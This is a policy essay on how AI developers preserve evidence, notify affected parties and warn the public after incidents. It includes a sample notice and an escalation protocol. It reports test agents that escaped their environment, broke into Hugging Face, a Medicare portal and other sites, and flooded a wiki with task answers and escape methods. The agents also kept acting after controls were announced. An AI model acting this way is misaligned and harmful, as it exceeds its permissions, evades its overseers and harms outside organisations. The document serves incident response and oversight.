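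The email was also wrong about credentials. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but OpenAI's later statement, much of which Gibson (2026) reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. For 18 days, anyone who relied on the email had less reason to change passwords or save login records. A first notice can be worth sending early despite such mistakes, but it should ask the recipient to preserve more records than the known facts require.

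OpenAI's own records seem to have survived much better. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that the company is reviewing agent tests back to November 2025 and put the material at about 50 petabytes. In this case, evidence was therefore more likely to be lost by victim organisations that didn't know they had anything to keep.

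One of those organisations was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Services Australia. OpenAI judged that this case did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because the access the agent did obtain seemed consistent with public use. That may be a fair judgement about harm, but the institute's logs could contain evidence of what the agent tried just before it broke in elsewhere. A request to preserve evidence should go to every organisation the agent approached, including those it failed to enter.

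In its email, OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence". It is unclear which records Australian investigators then requested, whether OpenAI handed over the agent's transcripts, and whether anyone sent a formal preservation request. Albanese said the government would seek advice on a referral to the federal police, and in October it was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. The number of affected sites is also uncertain. OpenAI named four bodies in its statement, while Information Age counted at least five websites.

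If OpenAI had refused to help, Australia would have been in a weak position. It could not have used the CLOUD Act agreement to obtain the contents of an American company's account. A mutual assistance request sent on 24 September would have been answered in late July 2027 if it took ten months, and only if prosecutors could name a crime. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry and sent Kwon instead, and the committee had no practical way to compel a witness in the United States.

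The government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommends closer information exchange with developers, including staff secondments, and asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November. A reporting deadline would help preserve evidence only if the first report also had to go to the affected party, with a request to stop deletion.

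### Agreements made in advance

Two companies can give each other by contract most of what the treaties give the police. A clause might read:

> If either company notifies the other that an incident may involve both, then within four hours each will stop deleting the records named in the notice. Each will send the other a list of file hashes within 72 hours. Neither will resume deletion for 12 months unless the other agrees in writing or the law requires it. This clause does not oblige either company to disclose the contents.

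The 12 months would allow two months to prepare an assistance request and ten months to complete it. Leaving disclosure of the contents out of the clause makes it much easier to sign, because lawyers can argue about disclosure later without losing the evidence. The exception for legal requirements matters in Europe, where a contract can't override a duty to erase personal data.

Contracts suit the companies a developer already deals with, such as cloud providers and code repositories, but they can't cover everyone an agent might reach. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and it could hardly have negotiated with all of them beforehand. For parties without a contract, the developer can publish a promise, binding only on itself, to keep its records of any incident for 12 months after notifying an affected party, and longer if that party asks. Small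 organisations would benefit most, since they are the least likely to have a lawyer who knows what to request.

### Sending hashes first

Hashes can usually cross borders before the files do. Alder could send Birch the hashes of its transcripts on 3 March, and Birch could use them to check the files a year later. A single hash of the whole list would reveal even less than separate hashes.

Hashes are useful only if a hold keeps the original records from being deleted. A hash can also reveal the contents of a very short record, because anyone who suspects that a file contains only a certain e-mail address can hash that address and compare the two hashes. Alder can prevent this by adding a long random value to each short record before hashing it, and keeping that value with the record.

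Even a list of hashes needs more care in China. The country's Data Security Law defines data as any electronic record of information, which is broad enough to include a hash, so sending the list to a foreign police force could need approval. Lodging it with a law firm in Shanghai would keep it in the country and still record the state of the evidence on that date.

### Neutral custodians

A custodian trusted by both companies could hold copies of the records. It would need instructions from both companies and a duty to keep the copies if either stopped paying, unlike a forensic firm that works for one company's lawyers.

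It is usually better to have one custodian in each country and keep every copy in the same country as the original. Using a custodian in a third country sounds fair, but moving personal data there is itself a transfer, and courts in that country gain power over the copy. An American custodian could also face a US demand for files that it stores in Zurich.

Encryption can enforce the arrangement. Alder, Birch and the custodian could each hold one part of a key, and any two parts would open the files. Alder could not read Birch's records alone, or stop Birch and the custodian from opening them together. As with hashes, Alder could still leave files out. For a minor incident, the hash list takes less effort and gives most of the same protection.

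### National AI institutes

Several governments have institutes that test advanced models. An international network formed in 2024 includes the institutes of Australia, Britain and the United States, but not China. Institute staff can explain an agent's transcript to police who have never seen one. Developers can also obtain evidence from the institutes. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was working with AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, to obtain more details of unapproved actions by its agents, the news agency AAP reported. At the same time, OpenAI announced plans to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve how they run high-risk tests.

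These links are a poor substitute for legal powers. An institute generally can't order a hosting company in its own country to freeze a log, and giving the institute a file doesn't make the file admissible. The institute may also learn of an incident late. Australia's, for example, heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

The institutes would be more useful if they also received the first notice of an incident. If OpenAI had copied its email to the Australian institute, specialists there could have recognised an unusual incident before the agency did its daily mailbox check. The institute could then have called the agency's security team and asked it to save the logs. This requires no treaty because both are part of the Australian government. For this to work at night or on weekends, each institute in the network would need a duty officer, as the police contact points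 already have.

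## Deciding when and how to warn the public

Deciding what to tell the public is easier if developers split it into three decisions: whether to warn people so that they can protect themselves, whether to inform people they owe an explanation, and which details to withhold because an attacker could use them. Developers tend to see publication as one large step to take when they feel ready, because a public notice cannot be taken back and also reaches the attacker, reporters and thousands of people the incident did not affect. Engineers who receive a confidential warning, by contrast, usually know what to do with it.

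### Warning, informing and holding back

A developer should warn the public when people can still act to reduce the harm and the developer can't reach them all directly. On 16 July, for example, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, which takes a few minutes and helps whether or not an intruder has copied them. If readers can do nothing, an urgent warning will only frighten them. The decision rule for triggers gives how likely a threat should be before the developer issues a warning. In the rule's example, the threshold for a public notice was about a third.

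A developer owes people an account of an incident, whether or not they can act on it, if it affected their data, their systems or a public service they rely on, or if something the developer told them earlier has proved untrue. The developer can wait briefly for firmer facts, but it needs to set a fixed date for the account because there will always be a reason to delay further.

A developer should withhold a detail only if it would help someone repeat the attack while the weakness can still be exploited, and if readers don't need it to protect themselves. Working attack code meets both conditions. The name of a vulnerable product is a harder case, because it could help attackers but users may need it to protect themselves. Developers should not withhold details to avoid embarrassment.

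*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes a similar division by audience. The public would learn whether the developer has paused access, why there is an investigation, who is running it and when the next update will come. Officials and independent evaluators would learn much more, and only people working on a fix would see the details of an exploit. Any secrecy would have to be justified by a specific risk and reviewed later. The scheme is sensible, but it omits telling the public what to do, which is the main purpose of a warning.

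### Whether people panic

Officials often say less than they know because they fear panic. Sociologists who study disasters have mostly found that fear to be misplaced.

Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the field, defined panic as flight in which people lose self-control and disregard everyone else. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), he argued that people panic when they think they may be trapped, feel powerless and believe they are on their own. He and his colleagues later studied hundreds of disasters and seldom found panic. Lee Clarke also concluded that it is rare in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002), citing the evacuation of the World Trade Center, in which most people left in good order and many stopped to help others.

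A more common problem is that people do too little. In 1990, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed more than 200 studies of warnings and found that people usually check a warning with someone else, then decide whether it applies to them, before they act. Warnings worked better when they came from a credible source and were specific about the danger, the place, the time and what to do. A developer's support staff and any partner companies therefore need the same text before the developer publishes it, since worried customers will ask them whether the notice is true.

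In a 1991 paper, Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime compared five evacuations of an underground station in Newcastle to test the effect of candour. When passengers heard only an alarm bell, the station was still not empty after almost 15 minutes. When staff used the loudspeakers to tell them what was happening and where to go, everyone got out in under six minutes. Each method had only one trial, but the difference is large and nobody panicked.

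The fear of panic can itself do harm. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the Japanese government held back forecasts of where the radiation would spread, and some residents of the town of Namie fled to a district in its path. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, said in May that officials had feared causing panic, although they also had doubts about the forecasts' accuracy. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Caron Chess argue that people in authority may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves, though they call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

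There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this research. First, most of it concerns fires, storms and explosions, where people can see the danger and talk to those around them, while someone reading about a rogue AI agent may be alone with a phone. Second, Quarantelli's definition excludes people who stay calm, act in their own interest and still make things worse for everyone.

### Bank runs and hoarding

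Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1,000 each. Its loans will be worth $105,000 next year but would fetch only $70,000 today. Everyone gets their money if they all wait, but if they all withdraw today, the first 70 people in the queue are paid in full and the other 30 get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore hurry to do the same, even if she thinks the bank is sound. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out the full version of this argument in 1983.

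A frank announcement can set off a bank run. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank disclosed a loss of $1.8 billion and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. On 10 March they tried to withdraw about $100 billion more, and regulators closed the bank. The bank was weak, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money, but they did it so quickly that there was no time for a rescue.

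Hoarding works in much the same way. In September 2021, British news media reported that BP had told the government it would have to cut some fuel deliveries because it was short of drivers. The shortage had affected only a small number of stations, but motorists filled their tanks early, and within days about two-thirds of the independent petrol stations in the main trade association had run out.

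Before publishing a warning, a developer should consider whether people who act on it will leave less for others, as they would by withdrawing savings or stocking up on medicine. Advice to replace a password doesn't carry this risk, so there is no reason to delay it. If an agent had altered account balances at a bank, the developer should call the bank and the central bank first, so that the warning could include a guarantee that customers would get their money. Arranging the guarantee might justify a delay of several hours, but not silence, because the news would probably leak and customers would then hear it without the guarantee.

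### What false alarms cost

A mistaken notice may also make people less likely to believe the next one. The best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They calculated what share of each area's recent warnings had been false and controlled for other influences on casualties, such as the tornado's strength. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. False alarms affected casualties about as much as the time people had to take shelter did.

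Later studies of what people do had mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although their own estimates of how often warnings were false didn't match their county's record. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people protected themselves. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

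It's hard to see how false alarms could make people complacent if they don't know how many there have been. Something else about places with many false alarms may raise casualties there. But the surveys relied on what people said they did or would do, while Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries. False alarms seem most likely to have a modest effect.

Even a fairly strong effect would change the threshold for a public notice very little. If each false alarm also reduced the next warning's value by a tenth, the probability needed in the earlier example would rise from 33% to about 38%. Staying silent can also do harm, since Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that missed tornadoes reduced trust in forecasters just as false alarms did.

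The wording of a warning may matter more than small improvements in its accuracy. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. The volunteers followed the advice less often when it had produced more false alarms, but cutting false alarms slightly made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their trust in the advice and their decisions. A developer could similarly write "we think there is about a 40% chance that the intruder copied customer tokens". If it turns out that the intruder didn't, readers will know that the developer never claimed to be certain. Mileti and Sorensen also concluded that false alarms needn't weaken later responses if people understand why they happened.

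### The 38 minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The governor knew within two minutes that the alert was false. The agency said so on Twitter at 8:20. The governor did the same at 8:24 and later explained that he hadn't known his login details. The correction reached people's phones at 8:45.

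The Federal Communications Commission found that the agency had never planned for a false alert and had no correction ready to send. The agency's staff spent part of the delay asking federal officials about the right way to send one. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed tweets from that day and found that people had first tried to understand, check and share the warning. After the correction, many wrote that they didn't trust the authorities or hadn't known what to do.

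Most AI incidents won't frighten a whole state, but preparing a withdrawal in advance would still help. The person who approves a public warning should approve the text of its withdrawal at the same time. The withdrawal should go out through every channel that carried the warning, because someone who got an e-mail may never look at the company's blog. A developer can also set a time limit for the withdrawal, such as 15 minutes after responders establish that an urgent warning was false.

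### Staged disclosure and vulnerability deadlines

Staged disclosure means publishing what is known in a series of notices, stating how certain each claim is and correcting claims where needed. It lets a developer warn people on the first day without implying that the investigation is finished.

Software security has a longer history of deciding what to publish and when. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher tells a software company about a flaw privately and gives it time to prepare a fix. Deadlines stop the company from taking forever. The main ones in 2025 were:

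| Organisation | Time before publication |
|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University | 45 days after the first report |
| Google's Project Zero, ordinary flaws | 90 days; if the company fixes the flaw in time, details follow 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days, with the same 30 days if there is a fix |
| Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws | 120 days |

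The deadline for disclosing a flaw is much shorter once attackers are using it, because secrecy no longer protects users as well. In an AI incident, attackers are usually already using the flaw, so a developer can't justify its silence by citing the customary 90 days. Users can also act on a notice before there is a fix. For example, they can replace their tokens without knowing how an intruder got in.

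The 90-day limit suits technical details better. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it names the company and product within a week of reporting a flaw, and gives the date the deadline expires, but describes the flaw only later. A developer could do the same by confirming an incident within 72 hours and publishing the method once there is a fix, or after 90 days at the latest.

OpenAI roughly followed this pattern with the flaw that let its agents out of their test environment. On 21 July, while JFrog was still working on a fix, OpenAI described the product only as third-party software that it hosted internally. It identified the product as JFrog's Artifactory on 28 July. The next day, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that JFrog had confirmed the fix. Other companies that used Artifactory had to wait a week to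 learn that the notice concerned them, but if OpenAI had named it earlier, attackers would have known where to look.

### Hugging Face's notices of 16, 27 and 30 July

Hugging Face published its first notice before it knew who had attacked it, and then revised its account several times.

| Date | What Hugging Face published | What changed later |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An autonomous agent had reached some internal datasets and "several credentials"; the effect on customers was still unclear | The intrusion had gone further than this suggested |
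| 27 July | A timeline of about 17,600 actions; the only customer content accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets | The company became less certain about the datasets and changed its account of other parties' roles |
| 29–30 July | Modal's infrastructure was not compromised; the maintainers of ExploitGym, the hacking test, had no part in running it; the five datasets only appeared to be connected to the test | |

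In its first notice, Hugging Face said it didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested it could be either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely available model without any. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents came from a developer's own test. When a fact is unknown, it is safer to say so without guessing.

"Several credentials" also sounds smaller than what the company later found. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists an internal database, some source-code repositories and a stored object that contained 136 keys. The agents had also obtained permission to make changes, though Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it released. The company's advice to users was still sound because it had told everyone to replace their tokens as a precaution. A first notice can describe only what investigators have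 confirmed, so its advice should allow for a worse breach.

Hugging Face made a small but useful change to its wording about the five datasets, presenting a claim as an inference instead of a fact. The earlier text, which skybrian quoted on a discussion forum in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, called their contents "challenge solutions", as if Hugging Face had checked each file. By 3 August, the version that Schneier quoted referred to datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the test. Hugging Face also clarified that the whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside its own systems.

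The most damaging imprecision was about Modal. The earlier text placed the agents' base on a third-party provider's infrastructure, and news reports suggested that OpenAI's agents had got into Modal itself. Modal had to publish a statement that the agents had used only a customer's application, which anyone on the internet could reach without logging in. The corrected text describes the application as belonging to a user of the provider. Hugging Face could probably have avoided the problem by sending Modal the relevant paragraph an hour before publication.

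Forlini wrote that Hugging Face had "quietly updated" its post, which is a little harsh because the post's public version history shows the edits and their dates. Most readers don't look at version histories, though. OpenAI's method was better in this respect because it put dated updates at the top of its 21 July statement. But it was worse in that it left the sentence crediting OpenAI's own security team with discovering the activity uncorrected below the updates.

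Dubach argues that such changes aren't a sign of failure as long as the company discloses them, which seems right. None of the errors in Hugging Face's notices led to bad advice for users, and waiting until 30 July to publish an accurate account would have left users without advice for two weeks.

Publishing the notice early let users replace their tokens five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility and 11 days before the full timeline appeared. It is less clear whether it also helped to identify the source. The companies found the link through stolen credentials, which OpenAI would presumably have called about anyway, though the notice may have made that call easier.

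ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that on 25 July Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study. OpenAI replied the same day that its review was continuing and acknowledged that "speculative details" were circulating. A schedule of updates with dates would have left less room for speculation.

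### OpenAI's disclosures in September

OpenAI had told the public about the Hugging Face breach a day after learning of its own role. It spent much of September confirming or adding to what others had found.

| Date (US time) | Who made it public | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective | Agents had written thousands of posts on a German wiki |
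| 5 September | OpenAI | It had known of the episode and had not disclosed it |
| 9–10 September | Outside researchers and the press | Agents had used more than 10 other sites |
| 16 September | OpenAI | A disclosure framework and six reports |
| 23 September | The Australian government | An agent had broken into a Medicare portal in June |
| 23 September | Transluce, a research lab | Further attacks, possibly as late as 20 September |
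| 25 September | OpenAI | Agents had interacted with US government sites in unexpected ways |

The wiki case is the clearest test of when a company should inform people who are in no danger. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents posted about 17,000 times under more than 3,700 names on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They shared answers to timed research tasks and ways to escape their test environments. When a moderator noticed in June and began deleting the posts, the agents created backup pages. On 21 June someone browsed the wiki from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, and the editing stopped the next day.

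At least one person at OpenAI therefore probably knew about the wiki 76 days before the company acknowledged it. OpenAI explained that it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) as a research matter for technical publications. The wiki had seemed to the company to be another case of misalignment, while the Hugging Face breach went through the normal process for security incidents.

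This explains which team handled the wiki, but not why nobody outside heard about it. The moderator was cleaning up after OpenAI's agents and deserved a message in June. The public didn't need an urgent warning, because there was nothing for people to do, but it deserved an account by late July, when OpenAI was describing the reach of its agents and any reader would have assumed the description was roughly complete.

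More cases followed within days. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had used passcodes left exposed online to take figures from an FBI crime-statistics site, though the data were meant to be public. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) drew on six independent investigations and noted that the agents' use of the additional sites to communicate was not hacking. Each case was fairly minor, but together they made OpenAI's earlier account look incomplete.

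OpenAI conceded that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for employees to report safety issues. The framework should help OpenAI inform researchers and the public about cases like the wiki. But its reports may come months after an incident, which is too late for a warning, so the company still needs a faster way to alert outsiders when they can protect themselves.

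A week later, Transluce showed that much might still be missing. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that it found attacks on Data USA, which republishes government statistics, and on the University of New Mexico's digital library. Transluce had strong evidence of attempted hacking as early as March and weaker evidence from November 2025. OpenAI announced stricter controls on 18 August, but Transluce found activity up to 16 September and perhaps 20 September, including failed attempts to get into a cryptocurrency exchange. If Transluce is right about the dates, OpenAI had told the public about a fix that didn't fully work, and a developer should correct that kind of statement at once.

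The notice of 25 September was more precise than some of its predecessors. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), OpenAI looked for but did not find use of the Securities and Exchange Commission's credentials, access to accounts or non-public information, changes to its systems, or signs of a compromise. The agents had read public information there and at the Census Bureau. In *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports a more serious attempt against the Education Department and says that former officials had warned in August about intrusions of this kind. Sam Altman described the review as "extensive and ongoing", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), so readers could expect more cases.

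Politicians of both parties had already reacted. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, issued a press release that refers to reporting by The New York Times (*Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). By 1 October Hawley and another Democrat, Chris Murphy, had a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

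Not all of this can be blamed on late disclosure, since senators might have been just as angry about the attacks if OpenAI had revealed every one in July. But both inquiries followed new evidence or press reports about a breach that OpenAI had disclosed seven weeks earlier, so the first notice hadn't settled the matter. A company that publishes its own list of cases can also explain which are serious, but OpenAI mostly had to do that after the headlines had appeared.

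### Whether the Mythos warnings were marketing

Some people distrust warnings from AI companies for the opposite reason, because they suspect the companies of exaggerating. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic warned of severe cyberattacks if its Mythos model became freely available. Thallam heard from a Senate staffer that people in Congress were calling the warning a marketing exercise, and a BBC podcast discussed the same rumour. The suspicion isn't absurd, because calling a model too dangerous to release also suggests that it is very capable.

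Thallam replies that an engineer can sincerely believe in the danger while the company benefits from the publicity, and that nobody could prove or refute the prediction beforehand. Thallam also thinks the argument about hype turned out not to matter much, because OpenAI and Anthropic then had serious testing failures that established security practices could have prevented.

This is a good reason to improve test environments whatever one thinks of Mythos. It is less helpful to a hospital deciding whether to spend money on its defences because of Anthropic's warning, since the hospital needs to know whether the danger is real. By the autumn there was evidence that it was. The Hugging Face breach and Mythos 5's upload of a malicious package make it hard to dismiss the warning as an advertisement, though they don't confirm the most dramatic predictions.

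A developer can make its warnings easier to believe by giving outsiders something to check. If its model has found 200 software flaws, it can't safely publish them before they are fixed. But it can publish a hash of each report now and the report itself later, so anyone can confirm that it had the findings when it gave the warning. Independent testers could also publish their own results on the same day as the warning.

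The notice should not include sales material. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented", described its models' abilities as state of the art and encouraged security teams to apply for access to them. The offer may have been useful to defenders, but it gave cynical readers a reason to doubt the rest of the statement. OpenAI could have made the offer just as effectively in a separate post a week later.

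### A model notice

Dubach sorts claims about the July breach into confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected, which work well as headings in a notice. An "assessed" claim is an interpretation for which the company gives its evidence. The notice should also include advice and the exact time of the next update. Hugging Face gave no time for its next update on 16 July, and OpenAI promised its report only "in the coming weeks". One reader asked in a comment under Hugging Face's notice how to receive future ones.

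The example below continues the invented case of Alder AI, whose agent entered Birch Health's file store on 3 March. It is Alder's second public notice, so it includes a correction. Birch has agreed to be named and has checked the text.

> **Alder AI security notice 2: AI agent entered Birch Health's file store**
>
> 5 March, 18:00 UTC. This replaces our notice of 4 March.
>
> **Confirmed:** On 3 March, one of our AI agents entered a Birch Health file store without permission during an internal test. It downloaded 16 files. Nine contain patients' names and appointment dates. We stopped the agent the same day.
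>
> **Assessed:** We think the agent was looking for information to complete its task. We base this on its own record and the order in which it opened the files.
>
> **Unknown:** We do not know whether it entered any other organisation's systems.
>
> **What you can do:** If you are a Birch patient, you do not need to change your password. Birch will write to everyone named in the files by 9 March. Neither company will phone you to ask for a password or payment. If you run a computer network, check for connections from 203.0.113.24 on 2 and 3 March, and call the security number on our website if you find any.
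>
> **Corrected:** On 4 March we wrote that the agent had downloaded 14 files. We found two more in a second set of logs.
>
> **Next update:** 7 March, 18:00 UTC, on this page and by e-mail to subscribers, even if we have learned nothing new.

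## Writing the protocol down and testing it

Official guidance still leaves developers to draft most of a protocol themselves. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The agencies advise companies to set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, but list severity scores among the areas for future work.

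The agencies also define an incident more narrowly than a protocol should. They count only "uninstructed" actions by an agent, so an agent that obeys a hidden command planted by an attacker falls outside the definition. A company whose files the agent copied needs the same warning whether the agent acted uninstructed or obeyed an attacker.

### A sample protocol

The table is an example that combines the triggers, probabilities and deadlines discussed so far. A developer should replace the numbers with its own.

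| | Level 1: lesson | Level 2: internal breach | Level 3: outside contact | Level 4: public danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A near miss that could have been severe, or an abnormal change in a rate | An agent or intruder gains control of an internal system, or a route out of a test environment | An agent acts on an outside system without permission; someone steals model weights; a model gives expert-level help with a weapon; the developer cannot confirm that it can stop its agents | People outside may come to harm and can still protect themselves |
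| Confidence needed | 20% that it could happen elsewhere, or 50% that the change is more than chance | 5% | 1% for confidential notices; 33% for a public account | 33% for a public warning; confidential notices as at Level 3 |
| Recipients | Other developers | Owner of any flawed software; other developers; an outside evaluator | Affected party first, then owners of services the agent used, other developers and government | Everyone at Level 3, plus emergency services if lives are at risk, and the public |
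| Deadline | 30 days | 72 hours | 4 hours for the affected party; 24 hours for the rest | 1 hour for affected parties and emergency services; 12 hours for the public |
| Evidence hold | Records of the run, for 90 days | Every system the agent could reach, for 12 months | As at Level 2, plus a request to keep logs to everyone the agent approached | As at Level 3, plus a copy with an outside firm |
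| Public step | Rates in a quarterly summary | Account within 90 days | Account within 72 hours; technical details after a fix, or after 90 days at the latest | Warning, with the text of its withdrawal ready |

The time limits run from the moment any employee first sees the event. Staff should count events together if they have the same apparent cause and occur within a six-month period. If staff can't decide between two levels, they should choose the higher one. Failed attempts to escape a test count toward the Level 1 rates.

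The 24-hour limit on telling the government has a precedent in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which proposes the same limit by law, after developers have settled which events count as incidents.

A real protocol needs to list named offices and phone numbers, because "government" is too vague. In the United States, CISA would be an obvious choice, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the White House had left the agency out of its new group. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. A developer should list at least two offices and check every few months that someone still answers at each.

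The table doesn't cover reports to the police about individual users. A mistaken report can seriously harm an innocent person, so a 1% threshold would be far too low.

### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

Anyone on call should be able to declare Levels 1 to 3 without asking permission. The incident lead or a deputy declares Level 4. Lowering a level should require two people, including one from outside the team whose work would stop, because that team has the most to lose from a pause.

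Delays need tighter limits than declarations:

| Step | Who may delay it | Longest delay | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the activity (Levels 2 to 4) | Nobody, unless responders show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | None | Software stops the runs |
| Warn the affected party | Head of security | 2 hours, once | Duty officer sends the approved template |
| Tell other developers and government | Head of security | 24 hours, once | Duty officer sends the approved template |
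| Warn the public | Chief executive or deputy | 6 hours, once | Duty officer publishes the confirmed facts and advice |
| Publish an account | Chief executive or deputy | 7 days, once | Duty officer publishes a short statement and the date of the next one |

The person who delays a notice must write down the harm that sending it would cause, the evidence for that harm and the time when the delay ends. In the invented Alder case, an acceptable entry might be:

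> 3 March, 14:20 UTC. We are delaying the notice to Birch until 15:00 while we look for a phone number, because the agent may be able to read Birch's e-mail. The head of security approved the delay.

A written request from the police could also justify a delay, as could an attacker who is still inside a system and would destroy evidence. Wanting a complete account is not a good enough reason, and neither is a product launch or fear of a lawsuit.

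Following a default will sometimes mean sending a mistaken notice. The developer can limit the damage from mistaken public notices by having the duty officer publish only confirmed facts. Software can pause a test by itself, but a person should send the messages, since an automatic notice could reach the wrong company or disclose a password.

### Commercial and legal pressure

A research team with a deadline has a reason to treat an internal breach as an interesting result that it doesn't have to report outside the organization. Lawyers may want more certainty than the table requires, since a plaintiff can quote an early admission in court. Executives may prefer to avoid sharing intelligence with competitors, keep the evidence hold narrow, or publish bad news late on a Friday, when fewer people will notice it.

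Xiyue argues that although the developer has the fastest access to the evidence, it should not certify its own account as final, because it also has strong financial and political reasons to settle on a coherent story. Xiyue proposes having an independent evaluator challenge the account and keeping a record of who made the final decision, when and on what basis.

Affected parties have interests too. ITPro reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences. Whatever the merits of that request, the engineers who exchange indicators shouldn't also have to negotiate compensation, because each side would be more guarded in what it says.

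Outsiders cannot easily tell a careful investigation from stalling. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report once its review was complete but had not given a date. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying that the investigation was continuing.

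An outside reviewer can detect most of this pressure by comparing times. The raw logs show when an employee first opened an alert, and the protocol's records show when someone declared a level and sent each notice. If notices about embarrassing incidents take three times as long as notices about attacks by outsiders, the developer should explain why.

The reviewer should also examine a random sample of the alerts that staff closed without declaring a level. If none of 300 sampled alerts warranted one, the true share is probably below 1%. But at 40 alerts a day, even 1% would be 146 missed incidents a year, so this result is only moderately reassuring. The reviewer can publish the number of declarations, delays and wrongly closed alerts without revealing anything about how the models work.

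### Exercises from 2024 to 2026

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident, while in an operational exercise they carry out the response steps on real or copied systems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for both, arguing that existing incident response plans don't fit the risks of frontier AI.

The best-known tabletop exercises are the two that CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative ran in 2024. Microsoft and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI, hosted them. About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part across the two, according to CISA's announcement of the resulting playbook.

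The first exercise took place in June in Reston, Virginia, and lasted four hours. According to CISA's press release, it simulated a cybersecurity incident in a system that uses AI, and participants worked out how their organisations would share information. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the National Security Agency among the participants. The most practical result, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), was that CISA and the companies learned whom to call at each other's offices.

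CISA had planned to publish the playbook before the second exercise, but instead used the exercise to test a draft with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. That order was better because CISA could still correct the text. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* provides the scenarios for others to use but does not identify what the second exercise changed in the draft.

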